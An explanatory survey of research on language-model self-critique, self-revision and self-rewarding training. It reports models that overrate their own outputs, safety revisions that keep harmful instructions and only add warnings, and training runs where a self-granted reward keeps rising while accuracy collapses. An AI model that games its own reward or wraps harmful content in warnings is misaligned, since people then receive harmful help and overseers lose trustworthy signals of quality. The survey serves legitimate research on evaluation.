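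Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. Stored critiques can help reveal patterns, such as repeated objections to harmless subjects, but they are less reliable for explaining why a particular answer changed. In the grocery example, the model revised a reply it had just called perfect, so that critique can't explain the new wording. Even when a critique is correct, the model might have fixed the fault without it.

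To use critiques as an audit record, a developer would need to test a sample of them. For each one, the model could revise the same draft several times with the critique and several times without it. If the suggested change appears in 90% of the revisions made with the critique and 20% of those made without it, the critique probably had a large effect. If it appears in 90% of both, the critique describes a change that the model usually makes anyway.

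## Do revisions change substance or wording?

A revision can follow a critique closely without fixing what is wrong with the reply. If the critique is that a reply about stealing doesn't mention the law, adding a sentence about the law is enough to address it, even if the rest of the reply stays the same.

A revision is substantive if it removes the error from a flawed answer, or the usable harmful content from a harmful one, so that it gives someone who wanted to do harm no more help than a refusal would. A new tone, a disclaimer, extra length or a tidier layout changes only the wording or presentation, even if readers prefer the result.

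Suppose a user asks how to read a colleague's private email, and the draft gives five steps that would work. One revision warns that this is illegal, asks the user to respect the colleague's privacy, and then gives the same five steps. Another declines and suggests asking the colleague for the message. Only the second changes the substance. Similarly, suppose a train leaves at 2:40 and takes 95 minutes, and the draft says it arrives at 4:05. Changing only the time to 4:15 corrects the error, but setting out the calculation in numbered steps does not if the answer is still 4:05.

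A revision can also remove only part of the harmful content. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses two kinds of safer reply to a harmful request: a refusal with no practical information, and a "softened" version of a harmful draft. The softened version replaces specific instructions with a statement that something is possible, hints at a harmful tactic without naming it, or describes what happens without explaining how to do it. Removing the instructions takes away information a reader would need to cause harm. Hinting may remove very little, because a reader who understands the hint still learns the tactic. With insults, the wording is the harm, so deleting a slur is a substantive change even if the rest of the sentence stays the same.

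### A translation that only sounded better

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, on three tasks. The models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, wrote texts that had to include about 30 given words, and solved math problems. Each model criticized and revised its own work for up to ten rounds. The researchers kept a new version only if the model scored it higher than the old one.

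They wanted to measure self-bias, the amount by which a model overrates its own output. Write ŝᵢ for the score that a model is expected to give its i-th answer and sᵢ for the true score. Over n answers,

self-bias = (1/n) · Σ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)

A positive value means the model overrates its work on average. The average can be zero even if the model overrates most of its answers, for instance if it overrates nine by one point each and underrates the tenth by nine. The researchers therefore also measured how lopsided the differences were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

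Each translation started at 0 and lost one point for each minor error and five for each major one, down to a minimum of −25. Having people score every translation would have cost too much, so the researchers mostly estimated the true score with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference translation.

In one example, a Yoruba speaker says that some four-month-old mice used to have diabetes but no longer do. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored the translation −11. Two revisions later, "At this point" had become "Presently" and "he added" had become "he elaborated", but the error about diabetes remained. GPT-4 now gave the translation 0, a perfect score, while the human score was still −11.

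GPT-4 could correct these errors once a program marked them. The program had access to the reference translation and gave each error's location, type and severity, but no corrections. Within two revisions, GPT-4 translated the animals, their age and their recovery correctly, and the human score rose to −1.

Across the wider set of translations, GPT-4 and Gemini also gave their revisions higher and higher scores, but BLEURT scores did not improve. By another automatic measure, the revisions became more fluent and easier to understand. As a check, one graduate student rated 50 examples from before revision and after the tenth round for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, and found no measurable gain in quality. By the student's ratings, GPT-4 overrated its first translations by about 8 points on average, and the gap grew with revision.

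One person's annotations of 50 examples are weak evidence, although they agree with BLEURT. The acceptance rule also accounts for some of the growing gap, because any judge makes random errors and keeping only higher-scoring versions favours those the judge happened to overrate.

In the word task, by contrast, GPT-3.5 included every required word in about 2% of its first texts and in about 20% by the fifth round. The scores it gave itself rose faster than that, but the added words were a real improvement. A model can find a missing word by comparing the text with the list, whereas finding a mistranslation requires knowing Yoruba well.

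Xu and colleagues also tested whether wording alone could change a model's judgement. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to rephrase 100 translations by a different system, each in its own style, without trying to improve them. The quality fell, but all three models scored the rephrased versions more generously, relative to the true score, than they had scored the originals. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals. A developer who uses a model's own score to check that its revision is better than the draft may therefore reward a revision that changed only the wording.

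### Warnings and added text

Safety revisions can leave harmful text in place and add milder text around it. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, repeatedly told Mistral 7B to make its text less toxic, without asking for a written critique. They examined its responses to 300 prompts and found that in 87% of them the model tended to repeat the toxic phrase and add inoffensive text.

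In their example, a news item reports that a footballer was suspended for calling her opponents "a bunch of cowards". The second version adds that many people found the remark insensitive and that she apologized. The third adds a sentence about the effect on her team. All three versions include the insult, yet the model's average toxicity score fell over the rounds, perhaps because adding mild sentences can lower the score for a whole text even when the insult remains. It is debatable whether keeping the insult is a failure, though, since readers need the quotation to understand the suspension.

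Warnings are a more serious problem when the answer contains dangerous instructions. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters critique and revise their replies to 90 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 often recognized the problem but added warnings and kept the harmful content. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 usually failed because they did not notice the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. The researchers had first altered the models to suppress refusals, which may have made warnings more common than in an ordinary model that could refuse.

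Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026), in *Statutory AI*, measured how often replies from Mistral 7B and two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL 30B, were still harmful after the models revised them. They used 1,000 prompts designed to get past safety training, and compared four rounds of Constitutional AI's critique and revision with a single round in which the model also received relevant articles of French criminal law. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-5 judged harmful, then the percentage that Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

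| Model | Before revision | After four ordinary rounds | After one round with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 / 66.3 | 14.5 / 19.2 | 3.6 / 9.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 57.3 / 66.0 | 14.9 / 19.2 | 5.0 / 6.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6 / 94.1 | 29.5 / 42.8 | 21.8 / 30.3 |

If the judges are roughly right, most of these revisions were substantive. But a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a revision that kept every step and added a warning from one that kept a single risky detail. The legal version also came with a longer instruction, which ruled out harmful content even in fiction, so the law may not explain all of the improvement. The judges also gave a score that was supposed to fall if a reply became much less useful, but in every row it equals exactly 100 minus the percentage still harmful, so it provides no separate evidence about usefulness.

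Revisions that only add a warning to harmful instructions make bad training data. Fine-tuning on them teaches a model to warn the user and then give the instructions. If the draft and revision are used as a preference pair, both contain the same instructions, so labeling the revision as better rewards the warning but doesn't train the model to leave the instructions out.

### Changes inside the model

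Liu, Mao and colleagues also looked for changes in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. To measure toxicity, they trained a classifier on hidden states and checked how closely the model's states aligned with the direction the classifier associated with toxicity. To measure stereotyping, they compared the model's states with those that biased statements produced.

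Telling the model to avoid toxicity or bias barely changed these measures. On a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, the toxicity measure varied only between about 0.98 and 1.03 in the later layers. On the multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, the instructions reduced bias in the attention layers, which relate words to one another. But after the second round, bias in the feed-forward layers, where many researchers think models store knowledge, was higher than without the instructions. Liu, Mao and colleagues therefore propose that moral self-correction is superficial, meaning that the instruction gives the model a shortcut to an acceptable answer without removing the immoral content it has stored.

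The researchers' own results show that hidden states are a poor measure of whether an answer has improved. When they put the correct answer in the instruction, the model got every question right, but its hidden states still showed bias. This is expected, because a model has to represent a stereotype in some form to understand a question about it. Small internal differences can also matter, since the researchers could use them to predict with 88 to 98% accuracy whether one instruction would succeed where another had failed. All these results come from one model with 7 billion parameters.

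The multiple-choice questions have no wording to revise, so a model that switches from a stereotyped answer to "unknown" has removed the error, whatever happened inside it. Training also uses only the text of the revisions, so a change that is superficial inside the model can still produce a good example. The internal evidence is more relevant to whether a model will behave well in unfamiliar situations.

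Later work has mostly supported the hypothesis, but some of it comes from the same researchers. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked each of three small models which of two of its own responses, taken from different rounds of revision, was less toxic. Mistral 7B's accuracy was lower than the share of its responses that revision had made less toxic. The researchers conclude that a model can improve a response without recognizing that the new one is better. The two figures are only loosely comparable. The share of improved responses compares the first round with the last, while the accuracy test used two responses chosen at random from all the rounds, and responses from neighbouring rounds may hardly differ.

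*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) asks why self-correction works if it is superficial, and presents its answer as strong evidence for the hypothesis. Liu, Qi and colleagues cite one explanation, which is that the instructions make the model less uncertain about its answer.

### When only the format improves

Training can also raise a test score without making a model better at the task. For instance, two Qwen 1.5 models gained more from training than Song and colleagues had predicted, because the models learned the required answer format. Scoring the answers in two ways showed this. An "exact match" counts only an answer in the required format, while a "flexible match" also counts an answer found elsewhere in the text. The two scores differed before training but were the same after one round.

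Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems but puts 12 of the right answers in the wrong format, so its exact-match score is 48. If training raises the number of problems solved to 62 and fixes the format, the exact-match score rises by 14 points, although the model solves only two more problems. A flexible score, which accepts right answers in any format, rises by two points.

*The Calibration Floor* applies the same idea to revision and divides the change in accuracy into three parts:

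total change = change in content + right answers that become readable − right answers that become unreadable

The first part includes only questions where the program could read the answer both before and after revision. In early runs, some models copied a placeholder from the prompt instead of filling in their answer, or ran out of space before reaching one, so revision seemed to make them worse. With clearer prompts and more space, revision seemed to improve the same models on the same tasks. The change in content was small both times.

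The researchers then kept the written reasoning fixed and made the model end with a readable answer, for instance by allowing only the option letters. This removed a median of 71% of the difference between the total change and the change in content. The test is imperfect because forcing an answer gives the model another chance to choose one.

### Measuring substance

When a task has a checkable answer, the most direct way to measure a change in substance is to run the same check on the draft and the revision. A program can test code or compare a final number with the correct one. Scoring the answers under both strict and flexible format rules also exposes changes in format. Passing a check doesn't prove that the whole answer is sound, since code can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

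For harmful or open-ended text, people can compare versions without knowing which is the revision, and give a reason for their choice. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, used this method on 60 hostile texts. Qwen 2.5 7B rewrote each text twice, once changing only marked phrases and once free to change the whole sentence. The texts weren't the model's own drafts, but the method would work equally well for self-revision.

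All 31 annotators judged every pair. The free rewrite got the most votes on 39 texts, and the limited edit on 15. The main reason for 36% of the votes for a free rewrite was that the limited edit hadn't removed enough harm, while 42% of the votes for a limited edit were mainly because the free rewrite had changed too much. Asking annotators for reasons revealed these two failures, which an overall preference would have hidden.

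Automatic scores can hide what a revision changed. On half of the texts, Park combined a toxicity score with a measure of similarity to the original. The limited edit won 87% of comparisons when only similarity counted and 23% when only toxicity counted. Choosing different weights could support almost any conclusion, so it is better to report harm removed and meaning preserved separately.

Length needs its own control, because judges may prefer longer answers, and Song and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can inflate apparent gains by changing length. One way to separate the effects is to fit

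P(revision preferred) = σ(α + βd)

where σ is the logistic function, d is how many hundred words longer the revision is, and β is the effect of length. The preference at equal length is then σ(α). Suppose judges prefer revisions that are 100 words longer 70% of the time, so α + β is about 0.85. If β is 0.6, α is 0.25, and the preference at equal length is only 56%.

This adjustment can mislead for harmful answers, since refusals are often short because they leave out the dangerous steps. A better control is to add the revision's warnings to the original draft and score that version too. If it scores as well as the revision, the revision's score is not evidence that harmful content was removed.

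The most demanding test is whether someone can still recover the harmful content. Researchers could list the facts that make a draft dangerous, give the revision to people or a model that hasn't seen the draft, and count how many of the facts they can reconstruct. Some they will already know, so another group should try without any text. Let R₀ be the number recovered with no text, R₁ with the draft and R₂ with the revision. The share of the draft's added help that survives is

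(R₂ − R₀) / (R₁ − R₀)

Suppose readers recover 2 of 10 facts with no text, 9 with the draft and 8 with the revision. The draft adds 7 facts and the revision adds 6, so the revision keeps 6/7 of the draft's help, or about 86%, however many warnings it contains. This test would also show whether a softened reply that only hints at a tactic still lets readers work it out. It should count the most important facts separately, because removing one step can make the rest useless, but a reader may have lacked only a step that the revision kept.

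## What repeated revision does

Developers can repeat self-revision in two ways. They can have the same model revise a single text several times, as Bai and colleagues did with four rounds for each reply. They can also train a model on revised or selected answers, have the trained model write and judge new ones, and train again. A mistake affects only one text when a fixed model revises it, but with retraining the model can learn the mistake and repeat it in whatever it writes or judges next.

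### Accuracy after many rounds

The one-round formula extends to many rounds if the break rate a and the fix rate b stay the same. Write pₜ for accuracy after t rounds. Then

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ(1 − a) + (1 − pₜ)b

Accuracy stops changing when a round breaks as many answers as it fixes. That happens at

p* = b/(a + b)

Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − a − b, so

pₜ = p* + (1 − a − b)ᵗ(p₀ − p*)

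If each round of revision breaks 5% of the right answers and fixes 10% of the wrong ones, accuracy approaches a limit of about 67%, and each round closes 15% of the remaining gap. After five rounds, a model that starts at 50% accuracy reaches 59%, and one that starts at 80% falls to 73%. Individual answers keep changing even at the limit, where a model with 200 right answers out of 300 breaks 10 and fixes 10 in each round.

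The table applies the formula to the break and fix rates given earlier for four models. The last two columns are calculated on the assumption that these rates stay constant.

| Model and task | Before revision | After one round | After three rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 71.0% | 78.1% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6% | 92.1% | 90.3% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 34.5% | 34.2% | 34.1% |
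| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH | 84.0% | 85.1% | 86.4% | 87.7% |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They measured both rates in a single round and used them to predict later accuracy. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. The tests covered eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and eight benchmarks, though not every combination. When the researchers gave Llama 3 8B sets of starting answers with accuracies from 0% to 100%, accuracy converged to the same value. Their prompt only asked the question again, so these results may not carry over to revision after a written critique.

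In another test, Yang and colleagues added "Are you sure?" to the prompt, and Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell towards a limit below its starting point. They write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", because no number of rounds can take accuracy past the limit. That seems too strong, since a limit of 84% is a large improvement for a model that starts at 71%, and a better prompt can raise the limit.

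### When the rates change

Constant rates are a poor assumption when some errors are much easier to fix than others. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong and revision never makes a correct answer wrong. Ten of the errors are slips, each with a 50% chance of being fixed in any round, and the other 20 are misconceptions that the model never fixes. On average, the first round fixes 5 of the 30 errors, or 17%, and at that constant rate the formula predicts that accuracy will eventually reach 100%. But the fix rate falls to 10% in the second round and 6% in the third because most of the remaining errors are misconceptions, and accuracy never exceeds 80%.

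Yang and colleagues first allow for this in their derivation by giving each question its own rates, then assume that the averages over a whole benchmark stay constant. They checked this assumption for Llama 3 8B and found that the averages hardly moved. Their formula also predicts that oracle feedback, which prevents breaks, will lead to 100% accuracy as long as the fix rate stays above zero. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave models accurate feedback for ten rounds, but the models stopped well short of 100%.

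The derivation also assumes that the model sees only its latest answer and gets the same prompt in every round. Self-Refine shows the model every earlier version, and Constitutional AI draws a new instruction for each round. In both, the chance that a revision corrects a wrong answer or makes a correct one wrong may depend on earlier rounds.

### Scores from round to round

Madaan and colleagues report Self-Refine's scores after each round for three tasks, averaged over GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

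| Task | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reversing sentiment | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Writing a sentence with given words | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

Nearly three quarters of the gain in code speed came in the first round. In the sentence task, each gain was roughly half the previous one, as constant rates predict. If that pattern continued, coverage would level off at about 53%, well below what Huang and colleagues got from a clearer first prompt. In sentiment reversal, however, the largest gain came in the second round. Scores for acronyms didn't always rise, because a revision could improve one quality and damage another. Self-Refine therefore scored several qualities separately and used those scores to choose a version.

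In Constitutional AI, harmlessness scores rose with each of the four revisions, while helpfulness scores fell. The later gains are the least certain, because the preference models' scores are less well calibrated at high values. Bai and colleagues read samples and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and that any further improvement was harder to see. If the first revision has already removed the harm, three more mainly risk making the reply less useful.

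Self-bias, the amount by which a model overrates its own output, can also grow with each round. Xu and colleagues had a person rate a sample of translations. In that sample, GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 over ten rounds, Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9, on a scale from −25 to 25. Among the Llama 2 models, self-bias levelled off after the fifth round in the largest but kept growing in the two smaller ones.

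### Training on a model's own scores

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several responses, scores them itself, and learns to prefer the best to the worst. The trained model then repeats the process, so both its responses and its scoring change.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B using its own scores of its responses. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of scoring, chosen because the scores agreed with human rankings. For each new prompt, the model wrote four responses and scored each of them three times, out of 5. The researchers averaged each response's scores, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO.

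With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's 9.94% of the time after fine-tuning on human data, 15.38% after one round of self-rewarding, and 20.44% after two. (The paper counts the fine-tuning as the first of three iterations.) The model didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues take this to mean that the training mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

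Choosing the best of many responses also favours those that the model overrates. Xu and colleagues had Llama 2 7B score its own translations and choose the best. Its self-bias was 8.75 with a single sample and 20.9 when it chose from 32. They didn't train on the chosen translations, but a developer who did would teach the model to produce text that it overrates.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judge. Llama 3 8B scored each response 11 times, giving written reasons each time. For the response whose scores varied most, it then compared the judgements in pairs and chose the more accurate ones. The researchers trained it to prefer those judgements. They ran four rounds and compared the method with ordinary self-rewarding. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length.

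| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Self-rewarding had almost stopped helping by the fourth round. Meta-rewarding was still producing gains, but the researchers had trained the judge only in the first two rounds because its preferences were becoming distorted. When the model compared two judgements with different scores, it chose the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The average score it gave answers from the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Better answers can't explain the rise, because the original model hadn't changed.

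The extra training also improved the judge less than the win rates suggest. The researchers had each trained model score the original model's responses, then asked GPT-4 whether the highest- or lowest-scoring one was better. After four rounds, GPT-4 agreed with both methods' choices about 64% of the time. On 170 pairs that the models hadn't picked, agreement was 57% for meta-rewarding and 53% for self-rewarding, where guessing would give 50%. At least according to GPT-4, a judge this weak still improved the answers, which supports the view that noisy judgements can be useful in training.

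### Saturation and loss of variety

Song and colleagues studied why the gains run out by repeatedly training four Qwen 1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on their own filtered solutions to GSM8K. Each model reasoned about a solution before accepting or rejecting it. The generation-verification gap, which measures how much filtering improves the answers, fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds. Larger models didn't take noticeably longer. The researchers found the same pattern on MATH, a harder set of problems.

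The form of the judgement mattered more than model size. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged its solutions by the probability of the word "Correct", the gap disappeared after one round. Song and colleagues found that verdicts with reasoning slightly improved accuracy on most questions, while this quicker check pushed the answers to a question towards being all right or all wrong, which left no mix of right and wrong answers to filter.

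The researchers measured variety with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model has probability q of answering a question correctly, its chance of success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Over successive rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k. For example, suppose training raises a model's accuracy on one question from 30% to 90% but lowers it on another from 5% to zero. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 17.5% to 45%. But given 100 attempts at each question, the model would almost certainly have solved both before training, and now it can solve only one. Song and colleagues suggest that models may fail to recognize rare correct answers and so filter them out. If the model then stops producing those answers, later rounds can't select them.

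Developers can try to preserve variety by changing the instructions. Bai and colleagues expected that using more principles would make revisions more varied, which would give reinforcement learning more behaviours to explore. They didn't measure variety, and adding principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores.

### What happens in longer runs

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have continued self-training well past the point where accuracy stops rising. Most of them reward a model for agreeing with itself or approving its own answers and involve no rewriting, so they provide more evidence about self-judgement than about self-revision.

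*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a training run that rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Accuracy on held-out tests peaked, then collapsed at about the same time as the reward suddenly jumped. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

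The reward can even lead a model to abandon correct reasoning and give a wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues describe a small Qwen model that, after 846 training steps, was asked how much sucrose to dissolve for a solution. It calculated the correct 68.4 grams, then gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, then answered 0. Because all its sampled answers agreed, it received the full reward both times.

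A model's explicit verdicts can fail in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model evaluated its own solutions and earned rewards for those it approved. Accuracy rose strongly at first, but much later it dropped sharply while the reward kept increasing. The solutions had become formulaic and had little to do with the problem, yet the evaluator still approved them. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

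Rewarding variety may also help. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) predicts how large a bonus for exploring different answers must be to prevent collapse under a majority reward. In tests with a small Qwen model, every run collapsed when the bonus was 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none did when it was about 1.2 times. The model answered only 64 multiple-choice questions with single letters, so it is unclear whether the prediction holds for essays or long solutions.

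### Deciding when to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, such as the four in Constitutional AI. The model doesn't have to judge when a text is finished, but the developer has to check, on a sample with known answers, that each round helps on average. If each round makes a fraction a of the right answers wrong and corrects a fraction b of the wrong ones, the best number of revisions is zero when accuracy already exceeds b/(a + b).

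Self-Refine's stop signal is reliable only if the model can recognize a finished answer. A model that approves nearly everything, as ChatGPT did with its mathematics solutions, leaves errors in place, while one that rejects nearly everything, as GPT-4 did with graph colourings, keeps revising answers that are already right.

A developer can instead keep revising only while the model's own score rises. The model can overrate every version, but it must compare them correctly. Under a similar acceptance rule used by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 still gave its mistranslation about diabetes a perfect score. Stopping when the answer no longer changes requires no scores, but a model with a misconception may keep giving the same wrong answer.

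In retraining, the model's own reward is a poor measure of progress because it can keep rising while accuracy collapses. Every 200 training steps, Yuan and colleagues saved a copy of the model and had an outside judge, Claude 2, compare its answers to 253 prompts with those of the previous copy. This method assumes that the judge doesn't share the model's biases. Where answers can be checked, a held-out set of questions with known answers is safer, but it has to be fairly large. With 400 questions and accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the test would detect a collapse but could easily miss a small decline from one round to the next.

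## Is a separate critic better?

A developer who doubts a model's criticism of its own drafts can use a separate critic. This can be the same model in a new conversation, a different model of about the same ability, a stronger model, or a model trained to criticize. These options remove different sources of error.

| Critic | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new conversation | The influence of the earlier conversation, and of seeing the draft in the model's own turn | Everything the model doesn't know, and its taste for its own phrasing |
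| Different model, equal ability | Mistakes and preferences peculiar to the writer | Mistakes that both models make |
| Stronger model | Some gaps in knowledge and reasoning | Its own errors, including any it shares with the writer |
| Model trained to criticize | Bad habits of judgement, such as approving nearly everything | Errors in its training labels, and facts it never learned |

### The same error in two places

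*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested how much the position of an error matters. The model either continued from a wrong answer placed in its own turn or replied to a user message containing the question and the same wrong answer. In one example, the question asked for 1 + 1 and the wrong answer was 3. The model stopped when the error was in its own turn, but replied that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message.

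Write A for the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − A(error in the model's turn) / A(error in the user's message)

and sets it to zero if the model never succeeds in the second condition. A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message and 20% of the same errors in its own turn has a blind spot of 75%.

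The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning. When Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn, the average fell by 89.3%, to about 7%. The table shows the average share of correct final answers on three sets of errors.

| Errors | Number | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, then "Wait" | In the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to trivial questions | 286 | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
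| Mistakes planted in GSM8K solutions | 1,313 | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Mistakes a language model had made in mathematics | 448 | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

"Wait" contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to reach many of the right answers. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The blind spot wasn't limited to small or open models, since Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Reasoning models, however, had a small or negative blind spot, which means they did about as well or better when the error was in their own turn. A developer using a reasoning model may therefore gain less from moving the draft out of the model's own turn.

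### What the planted errors leave out

The benchmark contained only wrong answers, so it can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right one. "Wait" could make a set of mostly right drafts less accurate, much as the challenges in Laban and colleagues' experiment did.

The two conditions also differ in more than apparent authorship. A model continuing its own turn may stop because the answer looks finished, without judging it, whereas a user's message calls for a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position of the turn, and limits the claim to conversational role. Self-critique differs from both conditions because the draft is in the model's turn and a new message then asks for faults. That request may already have much of the same effect as "Wait", so the 64.5% figure isn't an estimate of how many errors self-critique misses.

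A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model noticed the mistake, either. It may have ignored the proposed answer and solved the problem from scratch, which is easy when someone else's mistake has been planted in a problem the model can already solve.

The effect is smaller for the models' natural errors. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. In the other cases, a model may have lacked the knowledge, or had it and still failed to use it. Either way, showing a model its own errors in a new conversation probably won't fix most of them.

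### Explanations for the blind spot

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets for supervised fine-tuning, the typical example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hmm". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 of these words in one and 170 in the other. People who write model answers, or choose between them, usually prefer polished text to text that includes a mistake and its correction.

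To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets. The blind spot fell by 76%, averaged over the three sets of errors. On the GSM8K errors, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the mistake was in the model's turn. Accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the mistake was in the user's message, which also makes the blind spot smaller, but most of the improvement came from the model correcting more of its own mistakes. More than 98% of the training examples weren't about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correction rather than new mathematical facts.

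Tsui also looked for a difference between the two conditions in the hidden states of two small models. The average difference is a direction that seems to represent whose turn contains the error. Shifting Llama's hidden state along this direction, towards the user's side, raised the share of right answers on the GSM8K errors from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the hidden states in this direction, so it must work mostly in some other way.

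Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's hidden state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes. If hₜ is the hidden state at token t, then

F = J_T · … · J₂ · J₁, where Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁

turns a disturbance at the start into the resulting disturbance after T tokens. Let ρ be the spectral radius of F, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It is a standard result that applying F again and again shrinks every disturbance to nothing exactly when ρ is below 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1.

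That claim needs much more than the standard result. It relies on the assumption that each token's hidden state is the previous token's state plus a smooth change. But in an ordinary transformer, each layer adds to the state from the layer below, and attention connects the tokens. The claim also relies on the assumptions that F has a single leading eigenvalue and that the Jₜ are bounded.

The link between a growing disturbance and a missed error is argued rather than derived. The reasoning is that the model becomes confident in an error that grows and can easily detect one that fades, but a faded error might equally leave nothing to detect. Only errors in the model's turn are treated as disturbances, while errors in the user's message count as ordinary tokens, even though both were tokens in Tsui's experiment.

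Their explanation of "Wait" has a more basic problem. Let κ measure the size of the change a word makes to the hidden state, relative to the state itself. They say that the word restores self-correction if

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

but their proof derives the opposite inequality before stating this one. To account for Tsui's result, they set ρ to 0.95, which gives a threshold of about 0.026, and estimate κ for "Wait" at 0.243. At that value of ρ, their own theory predicts no blind spot for "Wait" to remove.

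The paper's measurements fit its main claim, but the theory is at best a hypothesis. Two models with ordinary fine-tuning had ρ above 1 and blind spots over 60%, while two trained with reinforcement learning had ρ below 1 and blind spots under 10%. But the two types of model differ in many ways besides ρ. The results are also inconsistent, because the paper gives an average blind spot of 64.5% across the four models, while their individual figures average about 36%.

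### Reviewing in a new conversation

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, ran a more practical test that compared reviews of whole documents. Song used Claude Opus 4.6 to write ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each document. One planted error made a business-day function exclude Sundays but not Saturdays. The same model then reviewed each document three times in each of four ways.

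The table shows the average results. Precision is the share of reported faults that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines the two.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation, document only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original conversation, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New conversation, document and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
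| Original conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Reviewing the document alone in a new conversation was significantly better than a second review in the original conversation (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review there (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper claimed an advantage over all three alternatives, but that advantage came mainly from the first run. Song later excluded one run of single reviews because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. Including that run would have made all three comparisons significant.

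A difference in language complicates even the remaining result. The documents and the reviews in the original conversation were in Korean, but the reviews in new conversations were in English. The model may reason better in English, but the scoring program compared each finding with a Korean description of the error, which could have lowered the scores of the English reviews.

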